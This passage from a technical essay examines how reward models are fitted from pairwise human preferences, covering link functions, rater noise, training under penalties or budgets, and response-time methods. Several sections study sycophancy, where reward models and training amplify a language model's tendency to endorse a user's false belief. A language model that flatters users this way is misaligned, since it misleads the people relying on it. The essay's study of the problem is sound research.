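We can therefore infer little about the link from an average agreement rate. A rate of 70 per cent could mean that about 82 per cent of raters prefer the same response in every pair. It could also mean that raters are unanimous on 40 per cent of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. To learn more, we would have to compare agreement on different pairs. If raters also marked how strongly they preferred their choice, we could check whether they agreed more often on pairs with stronger preferences, as they should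 if the link rises with the reward gap. We still could not determine the link's shape unless the strength ratings were on a known scale.

Asking several raters about each pair gives a rough estimate of the majority preference. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) describes a collection of 4,030 jokes in which five people judged each pair shown to raters. If 70 per cent of people prefer one joke, a panel of five who all express a preference will favour the other joke 16 per cent of the time. Some cycles among panel majorities are therefore inevitable, even if the whole population has a consistent ordering.

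### Careless labels and the order of presentation

Liu, Wang and colleagues model a rater who pays attention to a share η of the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. This pulls every choice probability towards one half:

P = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2),

where p is the probability of a given choice when raters are paying attention.

Suppose attentive raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.903, but one label in five is a coin toss. The probabilities become 0.66, 0.74 and 0.823. Applying the logistic link to the first two gives 0.847 for the third, which is 0.024 too high. This error is more than twice the difference between the logistic and normal predictions in the original example. Modest inattention could therefore make the Bradley–Terry model fail a test even if it describes attentive raters perfectly.

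If raters are inattentive equally often on every pair, the labels still follow a shared link. That link keeps rising, though toward 0.9 instead of 1, so strong transitivity still holds. If raters are inattentive more often when answers are long, the link differs between pairs, and strong transitivity can fail.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, use the same formula for people who choose between two answers while using a chatbot. They note that the data alone cannot separate attention from preference. If a user picks model A's answers 60 per cent of the time, she may be fully attentive and prefer them 60 per cent of the time, or she may prefer them every time but pay attention only 20 per cent of the time. Companies can ask paid raters to label the same pair twice but, as Cai and Li point out, can't require this of ordinary users.

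The order in which answers appear can also affect the choice. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, describe a version of the Bradley–Terry model with an added term b for this effect:

P(first answer chosen) = σ(r(first) − r(second) + b).

If b, the log-odds advantage of coming first, is not zero, raters do not split evenly between equally good answers. Suppose A is better than B by 0.4 and b is 0.2. Raters choose A with probability 0.65 (log-odds 0.6) when it comes first and 0.55 (log-odds 0.2) when it comes second. The average of the two log-odds is the true gap and half their difference is b, so showing each pair in both orders recovers both, as long as b is the same for both orders. Pooling the two orders works almost as well here, giving a gap of 0.396. But if A were better by only 0.1 and always came second, raters would choose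 B more than half the time.

If raters give every answer a bonus that depends only on its length, that bonus becomes part of the reward inferred from their choices, and the choice probabilities still satisfy every condition for a shared link. No test of transitivity or additivity can therefore detect this kind of length bias, however many labels we collect. The same is true of any other irrelevant feature that adds a fixed amount to an answer's apparent reward. The tests can detect only effects that depend on the comparison, such as when an answer seems concise next to a rambling one but incomplete next to a thorough one.

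### Language models' own preferences

Chawla and colleagues tested whether the choices of seven open-weight language models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. They asked the models which joke was funnier, which person a self-driving car should sacrifice, which city had more people and which isotope had a longer half-life. Each task had 50 items. The models compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

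For each triple of items, the researchers calculated how far the third choice probability fell below the level required by strong transitivity. They compared the average shortfall with simulations from a single increasing link estimated from the data. In nearly every case the shortfall was too large to be sampling noise. It remained significant when they analysed each combination of prompt and order separately, although its size varied greatly. The excess was 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 on city populations and 0.092 for OLMo 3 on the self-driving car dilemmas.

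This is strong evidence against a shared link for these language models, but it is not evidence about people, and it does not rule out a single ordering in every case. Random utility models are all guaranteed to satisfy strong stochastic transitivity only if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item, although Chawla and colleagues write that they always satisfy it. The spelling-mistake example comes from a random utility model and violates strong stochastic transitivity. A cycle of majorities is harder to explain with one ordering. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

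Chawla and colleagues also fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models to human votes on the self-driving car dilemmas. The largest component (59 per cent of the weight) favoured children and pregnant women, another (26 per cent) favoured doctors and executives, and the remaining 15 per cent resembled neither. This suggests that people disagree in systematic ways, but they caution that their method can't separate several distinct orderings from noise that is correlated across items. Their transitivity results cover only the language models.

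### Individuals or pooling

Pooling raters can produce the same violations as pair-specific noise, even if every rater follows the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer the approach in X and Y, and give the same three answers X, Y and Z rewards of 11, 8 and 0. The other 40 per cent prefer the approach in Z, and give rewards of 3, 0 and 8. Both groups dislike the spelling mistake equally.

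| Source of the violation | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z | Chance that a rater repeats her choice between Y and Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward function, noise differs by pair | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 52% |
| Two groups, each following Bradley–Terry | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Over 99% |

The choice probabilities are nearly the same in the two cases, so anonymous labels would hardly distinguish them. Asking the same raters twice would distinguish them easily, because the predicted shares of raters who repeat their choice differ by 48 percentage points. With 100 raters, the standard error of that share is at most 5 points.

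Liu, Wang and colleagues propose using repeated labels to check raters' attention. They expect careful raters to be highly consistent, but they treat this as an assumption and try several rates of inconsistency. If they are right, most of the variation in preference labels comes from disagreement between people, not from individual errors. The link function would then describe how tastes vary across the population rather than how a person's error rate depends on the reward gap, and each person's choices would reveal little more than an ordering.

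Majority cycles seem to be uncommon in individual choices, at least between gambles. Group data are also mostly consistent with the weaker requirement that choices come from a mixture of rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues examined 107 sets of choices pooled across participants and found that four significantly violated the triangle inequalities, about as many as expected by chance. People may still disagree widely, since a population in which everyone has a different ranking also satisfies those inequalities.

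The source of the violations matters more for strong transitivity. If they come from pooling raters, a Bradley–Terry model for each group could still be correct. But if each person's own choices have pair-specific noise, a shared link function will be wrong even after raters are separated into groups. We can't tell which is the cause from the chatbot votes that Makur and Singh analysed, because those votes combine different people and different prompts.

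Weak stochastic transitivity within one person is therefore the best-supported of these assumptions, and it identifies only the ordering of responses. The logistic link may be a useful approximation for small groups of chatbots, but the exact reward gaps it implies have much less support. A direct test for language-model raters would need the same people to choose repeatedly among three or more answers to the same prompt, which none of these studies did. Twenty repeats of each pair, the number Tversky used, would be enough to reveal a violation as large as the one with the spelling mistake, if distractors could stop raters from remembering the answers.

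## What each use of a reward model needs

Whether an ordering of responses is enough depends on what a developer does with the rewards.

| Use of the rewards | What the developer must know | Effect of doubling every reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses to a prompt | The ordering | None |
| Maximising average reward when outcomes are uncertain | Rewards up to shift and scale | None |
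| Training a policy with a fixed divergence budget | Rewards up to shift and scale, with the same scale for all prompts | None |
| Training a policy with a fixed penalty | Every reward gap | The policy moves further from the reference policy |

In every row, the zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. None of these uses requires comparing the quality of responses to different prompts, which would take other kinds of data.

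### Picking the best of several responses

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that the result depends only on how the rewards rank the responses. If there are no ties, best-of-N multiplies a response's probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the model's responses that score no higher than that response.

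Suppose a model gives responses A, B and C equally often, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. If the user receives the highest-reward response from four draws, they receive C whenever it appears at least once, which has a probability of 1 − (2/3)^4, or about 0.80. They receive A only if all four draws are A, which has a probability of about 0.01. Rewards of 0, 1 and 100 would give the same probabilities.

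The ordering does not determine how large N should be. Going from one draw to four raises the average reward from 1.33 to 2.59, but whether that justifies four times the computation depends on how much a unit of reward is worth.

### Averages over uncertain outcomes

Suppose one action leads to C with probability p and otherwise to A, and another action always leads to B. The gamble is better when p is greater than

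(r(B) − r(A)) / (r(C) − r(A)),

which is 1/3 for rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Shifting or rescaling the rewards leaves this ratio unchanged. Taking square roots raises it to 0.58, so any gamble with p between 1/3 and 0.58 would switch from better to worse. This is how the choice of link reversed the value of the gamble in Wang and colleagues' example. To get every such choice right, a developer needs every ratio of this kind, which means knowing the rewards up to shift and scale.

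The ordering of rewards is enough to find the best response to a single prompt, and an unconstrained language model could give that response every time. The sizes of the differences between rewards matter when an action can have several outcomes, such as a command that sometimes fails. They also matter when something stops the policy from always giving the best response, such as a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

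### Why a fixed penalty needs the actual gaps

For a single prompt, the objective is the average reward minus τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π_ref is the reference policy. We can find the best policy in four steps.

1. Define π\*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/τ) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = τ ln(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ ln Z.
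3. Average this over the responses of any policy π and subtract the penalty. The terms in π_ref cancel, and the objective becomes τ ln Z − τ × KL(π ‖ π\*).
4. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the best policy.

The odds between two responses under this policy are

π\*(B) / π\*(A) = (π_ref(B) / π_ref(A)) × e^((r(B) − r(A))/τ).

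Adding a constant to both rewards changes nothing. Doubling the rewards squares the exponential factor, which has the same effect as halving τ. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often and τ is 1, rewards of 0, 1 and 3 make the new policy give C 84 per cent of the time. Doubling the rewards to 0, 2 and 6 raises that to 98 per cent.

Label noise therefore affects how far training moves the policy. In the earlier example of two groups of raters with the same rewards, the noisier group's fitted rewards were 0, 0.5 and 1.5. With the same penalty, those rewards lead to a policy that gives C only 63 per cent of the time, although both groups value C equally.

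The scale can determine whether training makes a behaviour more or less common. Shapira and colleagues show that τ can have this effect on sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to endorse a user's false belief. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses agree with the user, each with a reward of 1, and the other half correct the user. Nine-tenths of the corrections have a reward of 0, and one-tenth are excellent, with a reward of 5. When τ is 1, the excellent corrections dominate after training, and the share of agreeing responses falls from 50 to 15 per cent. If raters were five times as noisy, the fitted rewards would be a fifth as large, and the same training would raise the share slightly, to 51 per cent.

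### Why a fixed budget removes the scale

Kallus instead limits the divergence itself. The policy maximises average reward, subject to an average divergence from the reference policy of at most κ.

The solution has the same exponential form, with τ now chosen to make the divergence equal to κ. To see why, let π\* be the exponential policy with that τ, and let π be any other policy within the budget. Since π\* is the best policy under the penalty τ,

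(average reward of π\*) − τκ ≥ (average reward of π) − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ (average reward of π) − τκ.

Cancelling τκ shows that π cannot have a higher average reward than π\*.

If all the rewards are doubled, doubling τ as well leaves every ratio r/τ unchanged. The policy and its divergence therefore stay the same, and that policy is still the solution. The developer doesn't need to know the unit of reward, because the budget determines τ. This argument applies only when the budget is small enough to bind. In the example, a policy that always gives C has a divergence of ln 3, or 1.10, so κ must be below that.

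The table compares the two methods. The budget of 0.574 is the divergence of the policy in the top row.

| Rewards of A, B and C | Chances of A, B and C with penalty τ = 1 | Chances of A, B and C with budget κ = 0.574 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 4%, 11%, 84% | 4%, 11%, 84% |
| 5, 6, 8 | 4%, 11%, 84% | 4%, 11%, 84% |
| 0, 2, 6 | 0%, 2%, 98% | 4%, 11%, 84% |
| 0, 0.5, 1.5 | 14%, 23%, 63% | 4%, 11%, 84% |
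| 0, 1, 1.73 | 11%, 29%, 60% | 2%, 16%, 82% |

The budget can correct for a change of unit, but the square-root rewards in the last row change the ratio of the gaps, which the budget cannot correct for. Here the mistake lowers the policy's average reward only slightly, from 2.65 to 2.63, measured with the original rewards.

Kallus's budget is an average over all prompts, and the same τ applies to every prompt. If raters judge poems with less noise than proofs, the fitted gaps between poems will be too large relative to the gaps between proofs, and the policy will use too much of its budget on poems. A developer who tries several penalties and keeps the one that gives a chosen divergence is in effect using a budget, with the same advantage and limitation.

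### What a wrong link does

Suppose raters compare A, B and C equally often, and their rewards are again 0, 1 and 3. The raters follow the link

F(g) = ½σ(4(g − 1.5)) + ½σ(4(g + 1.5)),

which is nearly flat for small gaps and then rises steeply. They choose B over A 56 per cent of the time, C over B 94 per cent of the time, and C over A 99.9 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits rewards of 0, 0.34 and 3.64. The order is right, so best-of-N would work perfectly, but B now looks hardly better than A. A policy that gives C one time in five and A otherwise has a true average reward of 0.6, which is worse than always giving B. The fitted rewards put it at 0.73 against 0.34.

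Shapira and colleagues give a more extreme counterexample, in which the fitted rewards reverse an average gap. Two responses, a and b, agree with a user's false belief, and two others, c and d, correct it. The reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Raters choose an agreeing response over a correcting one with these probabilities:

| | Over c | Over d |
|---|---|---|
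| a | 0.414 | 0.126 |
| b | 0.356 | 0.980 |

If we convert each probability to log-odds and average them, weighting each response by how often the reference policy gives it, the agreeing responses score 0.316 higher than the others. But the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards score them 0.066 lower on average. When the penalty is heavy, training makes agreement more common if the average gap is positive and less common if it is negative, so the two calculations predict opposite effects.

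They differ because a single lopsided pair dominates the average log-odds. Raters choose b over d 98 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 3.9. The correcting responses win 52 per cent of the comparisons between the two groups. The Bradley–Terry fit reproduces that rate, and its average gap is also in their favour.

In this example, the logistic curve is wrong, and so is the assumption that a reward function explains the choices. Most raters choose b over d, d over c, and c over b, and no reward function fits this cycle under any link, even one that differs from pair to pair. There is therefore no true average gap, so neither 0.316 nor −0.066 is correct.

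Shapira and colleagues also bound how far the two calculations can differ. If the true and fitted probabilities for these pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ, the fitted average gap falls below the average log-odds by at most ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error in the fitted probabilities. For an average error of one percentage point, this bound is 0.11 if the probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.51 if they lie between 0.02 and 0.98.

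Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. For each of many prompts containing a mistake, they scored 64 responses that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on about 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The language model wrote the two sets of responses under different instructions, so part of the gap in reward may come from differences in style.

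### Training for the right order

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, start from best-of-N sampling and argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, a property they call order consistency. They assume that raters are more likely to choose the better response when the gap in quality is larger, without assuming a particular curve for how that probability rises with the gap.

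Their method replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with ordinary classification.

1. Split each labelled pair into two separate examples.
2. Label the chosen response as a winner and the rejected response as a loser.
3. Train any standard classifier to predict whether a response is a winner.
4. Use the log-odds of its prediction as the reward.

With unlimited data and no restrictions on the classifier, the predicted probability is the response's win rate against the opponents it meets. Halpern and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry fit also ranks responses by this win rate when both responses in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution. The two methods then produce the same ranking, even if the logistic link is wrong. Any difference between them in practice must come from limited data or how the networks generalise.

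The classifier can overstate the gaps between rewards. If raters follow the logistic link and compare A, B and C equally often, the three win rates are 0.16, 0.43 and 0.92. Their log-odds put B ahead of A by 1.37 and C ahead of B by 2.70, but the true gaps are 1 and 2. Using these rewards with a fixed penalty would move the policy too far.

Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs, using six base language models and two datasets of requests, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model labelled the preferences in place of raters, and its choices followed a logistic link with varying amounts of noise. The trained reward models each then picked the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better, and their advantage grew as the labels became noisier, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels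 were wrong.

These results show that a classifier can be a better way to learn from noisy labels even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. The logistic link was true in every run, so the results are not evidence that it is a bad assumption. Best-of-500 depends only on the ranking, so the experiment did not test whether either method got the reward gaps right.

### Fitting the link and the policy together

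Kallus's methods aim for the best policy under a divergence budget, which requires more than an ordering. They use the exponential form in reverse. For two responses y₁ and y₀ to the same prompt, any policy π defines an index

t = ln(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − ln(π(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)).

For the best policy, this index, t, equals the true reward gap divided by τ. The probability that raters choose y₁ is therefore some increasing function of t. This unknown function includes both the true link and the scaling by τ, so neither has to be known separately. Training has to find a policy whose index fits the labels when passed through some increasing function. Direct preference optimisation uses the same index but fixes the function as logistic.

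Kallus proposes three ways to do this, under the general name semiparametric preference optimisation (SPO).

**Profiled (PSPO).** This version finds the best increasing curve for the current policy, then improves the policy.

1. Calculate the index of every labelled pair and sort the pairs by it.
2. Fit the non-decreasing curve that makes the labels most probable. The standard algorithm averages neighbouring values wherever they are out of order, so sorted labels of 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.
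3. Hold the curve fixed and adjust the policy to make the labels more probable.
4. Repeat with the new indices.

The fitted curve is a step function, which is flat between jumps and so gives gradient methods little information. For language models, Kallus smooths the steps and mixes in a small amount of the logistic curve.

**Orthogonalised (OSPO).** This version estimates the curve by local averaging and doesn't force it to increase.

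1. Calculate the index of every labelled pair.
2. For each pair, estimate the probability that y₁ wins by averaging the labels of other pairs with similar indices, giving the closest ones the most weight.
3. Adjust the policy to make the labels more probable under these estimates, and repeat.
4. After training, check whether a higher index goes with more wins, and reverse its sign if it does not.

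The last step is necessary because a falling curve fits a reversed index just as well as a rising curve fits the correct one. Without this step, training could steer the policy toward the worst responses. Small errors in the estimated curve have only a second-order effect on the policy.

The **ranking version (RSPO)** adapts Han's maximum rank correlation method, which compares one labelled pair with another. It does not estimate the curve.

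1. For each labelled pair i, calculate s_i, the index with the chosen response in the place of y₁ and the rejected one in the place of y₀.
2. Combine every labelled pair in a batch with every other, and calculate the loss ln(1 + e^−(s_i + s_j)) for each combination.
3. Adjust the policy to reduce the average loss, and repeat.

The sum appears because Han's method is designed to give a higher index to a comparison that y₁ won than to one that y₁ lost. Swapping the two responses in the lost comparison changes the sign of its index, which turns the difference into a sum. The swap requires a symmetric link. Direct preference optimisation uses nearly the same loss, but with only s_i in the exponent.

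All three versions end by rescaling the policy to meet the budget. For a language model, Kallus approximates this by mixing the next-word scores of the trained and reference models, which works well when the two are close.

The guarantees assume that the identification conditions described earlier hold and that the network can represent the best policy. PSPO then converges to the best policy, but at an unknown rate. OSPO and the exact form of RSPO have known rates, though these can be slow. For one fairly rich class of policies, the error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels for OSPO and with the twelfth root for RSPO. Halving the bound would therefore take 16 times as many labels with OSPO and 4,096 times as many with RSPO. The version of RSPO that people can run has a still weaker guarantee because it replaces a count of correctly ordered pairs with a smooth loss.

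### Tests with simulated raters

Kallus tested the methods on artificial data with 20-dimensional contexts, 10 possible actions and a small neural network as the policy. Each run used 1,000 labelled pairs, and there were 1,000 runs. The raters followed the link

½σ(4(g − s)) + ½σ(4(g + s)),

where s ranged from 0 to 1.5. At s = 0 the link is logistic, and a response that is better by 0.5 wins 88 per cent of the time. At s = 1.5, the same response wins only 51 per cent of the time.

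With a divergence budget of 0.2, all the methods did well when the link was logistic. Direct preference optimisation got worse as s grew. RSPO held up better at first but then declined too, because its practical version uses the logistic loss. OSPO did best at every value of s. PSPO was less accurate than OSPO, but its results hardly changed with s.

The other experiment used a language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with 5,000 prompts and two responses to each. A separate 1.7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true rewards, scaled so that the gaps had a variance of 1, and Kallus simulated choices from the same family of links. Kallus did four runs at a divergence budget of 0.5. The methods again performed similarly under the logistic link, and direct preference optimisation again fell behind as the link changed. This time RSPO gave more stable results than the other two new methods, OSPO and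 PSPO. Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively because the experiment is small.

Both experiments show that a wrong link can harm a policy and that these methods can reduce the harm. Kallus generated all the preferences from known rewards, so the experiments don't test whether this holds for human preferences. Kallus also used the same link for every pair, which is the assumption that human choices give the most reason to doubt. The experiments therefore don't show how well the methods would work when raters find some pairs harder to judge than others.

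### Following only the sign

*Sign-SZPO* avoids estimating rewards or links by comparing whole policies. Its algorithm repeats five steps.

1. Make a small random change to the policy's parameters.
2. Run the old and new policies to produce N pairs of batches, with D trajectories in each batch.
3. Ask raters which batch in each pair has the higher average return.
4. Take a majority vote over the N pairs.
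5. Move the parameters in the direction of the random change if the new policy won, and in the opposite direction if it lost.

For a small change, the difference in value between the two policies is positive when the change points uphill and negative when it points downhill. Each step therefore moves uphill on average, provided the vote gives the correct sign. The link function affects how many votes are needed to get the correct sign.

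An ordering of individual trajectories would not be enough for this. The extra information comes from asking raters to compare the average rewards of batches. If trajectories A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 3, a batch of one C and two As has the same average as a batch of three Bs, so raters who judged averages correctly would be evenly divided between them. That tie implies that the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. But people may find it hard to average many trajectories, and small batches can give misleading results.

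In an example from the paper, one policy always earns a reward of 1. The other earns 2 with probability 0.1, and otherwise takes a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.8. The second policy is better on average, earning 1.1, but a rater who never errs and compares one trajectory from each policy will prefer it only 28 per cent of the time. The majority vote therefore favours the worse policy however many pairs raters compare. The paper proves that comparing batches of D trajectories shrinks the difference in value at which such mistakes can occur, roughly in proportion to 1/√D. The problem disappears with a linear link, for the same reason that pooling raters with linear links recovers their average gap.

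The experiments used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and 101 simulated raters who compared single trajectories. The main baseline was ZPG, which makes similar random changes but converts the raters' choices into value differences by assuming a logistic link. The table gives the average return of the final policies over 50 runs.

| Robot and method | Raters with a logistic link | Raters with a linear link |
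|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 |
| HalfCheetah, Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 |
| Hopper, ZPG | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Hopper, Sign-SZPO | 3,055 | 3,006 |

ZPG did slightly better than the other method when its assumed link was correct and clearly worse when it was not. It still learned useful behaviour with the wrong link, because the error changed the size of each step but not its direction. Training a separate reward model and then optimising a policy against it did far worse than either method, even with the correct link. On HalfCheetah this approach ended with a return of 9, so the limits of the learned reward model mattered much more there than the shape of the link.

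The published version of *Sign-SZPO* describes these experiments as a proof of concept, not a validation with human raters. The policies had about 6,000 parameters. The error bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so the guarantee is weaker for large language models, although the bound covers the worst case. The algorithm also needs new comparisons at every step, so an existing dataset of labelled responses is not enough.

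### When the Bradley–Terry model is enough

A developer who uses only the order of the rewards can often keep the Bradley–Terry model even if its link is wrong. Suppose all pairs share the same true link, which can be any increasing function, and every response is compared against the same mix of opponents. If A has a higher reward than B, A beats each opponent more often than B does, so A has the higher win rate. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by win rate, so it puts A above B.

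Sometimes even the relative sizes of the gaps come out nearly right. If raters follow the linear link F(g) = 1/2 + g/10 and the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3, the fitted rewards are 0, 0.44 and 1.33. The gap between B and C is still almost exactly twice the gap between A and B. Under a divergence budget, the change of unit would not affect the policy, so the result would be almost the same as with the true rewards. The earlier example, with a link that was nearly flat for small gaps, shows that this doesn't always happen.

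Keeping the model also has practical advantages. Sun and colleagues found it more accurate than classification when the labels were good. In Kallus's language-model experiment, the most stable of the new methods was the one closest to direct preference optimisation. A method that makes fewer assumptions may produce a worse policy if it is harder to train.

If links differ from pair to pair, the Bradley–Terry model can rank responses in the wrong order, as it did for the three responses that differed in accuracy and clarity. Classification would not help, because it also ranks responses by win rate. Kallus's methods assume a shared link, so they don't solve the problem either. Maximum score would rank the three responses correctly, but its count of correct predictions changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimise with a neural network. Kallus points out that replacing the count with a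 smooth logistic loss gives direct preference optimisation again.

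## Measurements that recover what choices leave open

If link functions differ between pairs, or if raters disagree, anonymous choices don't determine reward gaps, so no training method can extract the gaps from them. Other measurements can supply the missing information, but each requires a new assumption.

### Response times

People usually decide faster when one option seems clearly better. In psychology, the chronometric function is the curve that relates decision time to the perceived difference between the options. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) uses this function to find the better option without assuming a distribution for the noise.

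Let v be the gap that a rater perceives on one occasion, which is r(A) − r(B) plus noise with a mean of zero. She chooses A if v is positive and B if it is negative, and she decides faster when v is further from zero. The noise may be skewed and may differ from pair to pair, so choices alone do not show which response is better. But if, for every time t,

P(A chosen by time t) ≥ P(B chosen by time t),

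then r(A) is at least as high as r(B). The proof, which Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) give in an earlier version of the paper, comes down to four steps.

1. Let z be the size of perceived gap that takes exactly time t to judge. The rater chooses A by time t when v is at least z, and B by time t when v is at most −z.
2. The condition therefore means that P(v ≥ z) is at least P(v ≤ −z) for every positive z.
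3. The mean of v is the area under the curve P(v ≥ z) minus the area under the curve P(v ≤ −z), so it cannot be negative.
4. The noise has a mean of zero, so the mean of v is r(A) − r(B).

The argument works for any decreasing chronometric function, provided it is the same for choices of A and choices of B. Suppose 60 per cent of choices favour A, and half of those take less than five seconds. The condition then allows up to 75 per cent of the choices of B to take less than five seconds, because 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6 × 0.5.

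In the earlier example of skewed noise, A was better by 1, but raters perceived a gap of −1 with probability 0.6 and a gap of 4 with probability 0.4. If a gap of v takes 8/|v| seconds to judge, raters who choose A take two seconds and those who choose B take eight. A is ahead until the eighth second and B is ahead after that, so neither response meets the condition. We can't tell which is better, but we also avoid concluding from the majority that B is. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) shows that an analyst who knew the chronometric function could recover the whole distribution of v. Here, the analyst could convert the two times back to gaps of 4 and −1, which, weighted by their probabilities, have the correct average of 1.

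If the noise is symmetric, the better response always meets the condition. Choices then reveal the order of any two responses that raters compare, and response times can also reveal the order of two responses that raters never compare. Suppose raters choose A over Z in more than half of their comparisons of the two, and let θ be the time by which they have chosen A in exactly half of all those comparisons. Then θ is the time it takes to judge the median perceived gap, which equals r(A) − r(Z) because the noise is symmetric. If θ is shorter for A against Z than for B against Z, A has a higher reward than B.

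The same comparison works for any two pairs that share a chronometric function. Response times can therefore reveal the order of the gaps even when each pair has its own link, which choices cannot do. In the earlier spelling-mistake example, raters preferred X to Y 95 per cent of the time and Y to Z only 60 per cent of the time, although the second gap was larger (0.25 against 0.10). If a gap of v takes 1/|v| seconds to judge, θ is 10 seconds for X against Y and 4 seconds for Y against Z, and the shorter time correctly identifies the larger gap.

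Real raters would probably notice the spelling mistake at once. Benkert and colleagues acknowledge that people may decide faster on pairs that are easier to compare, even when the difference in utility is the same. If so, response times would exaggerate the importance of the spelling mistake, just as the logistic link did.

### Tests on snacks and lotteries

The 2021 paper tested the method for symmetric noise on data from 31 people, using each person's choices between 17 snacks and a reference snack to predict their choices among the 17. According to Benkert and colleagues, about 80 per cent of the predictions were correct, compared with about 74 per cent for a standard logit model. Some predictions needed no response times, because the person liked one snack more than the reference and the other less. For predictions that did need them, accuracy was about 65 per cent. It rose towards 100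 per cent as Benkert and colleagues restricted the test to pairs with larger differences in θ. They think this suggests that chronometric functions vary between pairs, although larger differences in taste would also be easier to predict.

In the same data, the condition that allows for skewed noise held for just over 60 per cent of choices. For the rest, the analyst would have to assume that the noise is symmetric or accept that the preference is unknown.

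In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani repeated the exercise with choices between lotteries. The response-time method predicted 76 per cent of new choices correctly in one dataset and 72 per cent in another, while none of four standard models exceeded 60 per cent. They then assumed a shared link to predict how often people would choose each lottery. The method's average errors were 21 and 26 percentage points, compared with 14 and 19 for the best standard model in each dataset. The shared link may have been wrong, but predicting frequencies is also a different task from predicting majorities.

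People in these lottery experiments made the same choice 12 or 20 times under each set of conditions, which let the researchers estimate a distribution of response times. One timed label per pair would not be enough to do this. Response times also depend on how fast the rater reads and how long the answers are. Benkert and colleagues suggest dividing each response time by the same person's time on a simple baseline question. This corrects for a rater's general speed but not for the length of a particular answer.

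### Learning from relative strength

ResponseRank, Kaufmann and colleagues' method, needs only a rough signal of how strong each preference is, such as a response time, a rater's own statement or the agreement between raters. Training has four steps.

1. Group comparisons in which the signal should have the same meaning, such as those by one rater.
2. Rank the comparisons in each group from the strongest preference to the weakest, for example by putting the fastest decisions first.
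3. Add an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom of each ranking.
4. Adjust the reward model to make these rankings as probable as possible.

For the last step, let s be each comparison's predicted reward for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one. Under the model, the probability that a comparison ranks first in its group is its e^s divided by the sum of e^s over the group. The same rule then applies to the remaining comparisons until all are ranked.

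Suppose a group has two comparisons, one fast and one slow. If the reward model predicts a gap of 2 for the fast one and 1 for the slow one, the ranking has a probability of 0.49. Swapping the two gaps lowers the probability to 0.22, although the model still predicts both of the rater's choices correctly. If a group has only one comparison, with predicted gap s, the probability is σ(s), the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

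A reliable signal gives the order of reward gaps by size, even if comparisons don't share a link function. If the set of responses is rich enough, that ordering identifies rewards up to shift and scale. With limited data, the sizes of the fitted gaps also depend on the exponential formula, which, like the logistic link, is an assumption.

In simulations, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tested it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model answers, with four judgements per pair. They measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models.

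| Strength signal | Result on RewardBench 2, compared with Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four judgements | 3.0 percentage points better |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 0.6 points better, not statistically significant |
| Response time | Poor |

Response times may have failed because the crowdworkers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which added time unrelated to preference strength. Stated strength had only two levels, and people may apply such labels inconsistently. Even if a rater always used "clear" for gaps above some threshold, her labels would not show which gaps within a level were larger.

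Agreement between raters worked best, but using it again requires assuming a shared link. Agreement estimates a choice probability from four labels, so ranking gaps by it assumes that raters agree more whenever the gap is larger. But raters would also agree about an obvious spelling mistake, even if it barely affected the reward. The improvement on RewardBench 2 does not show that the fitted gaps were more accurate, because the benchmark tests whether a reward model ranks answers correctly.

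### Gambles between responses

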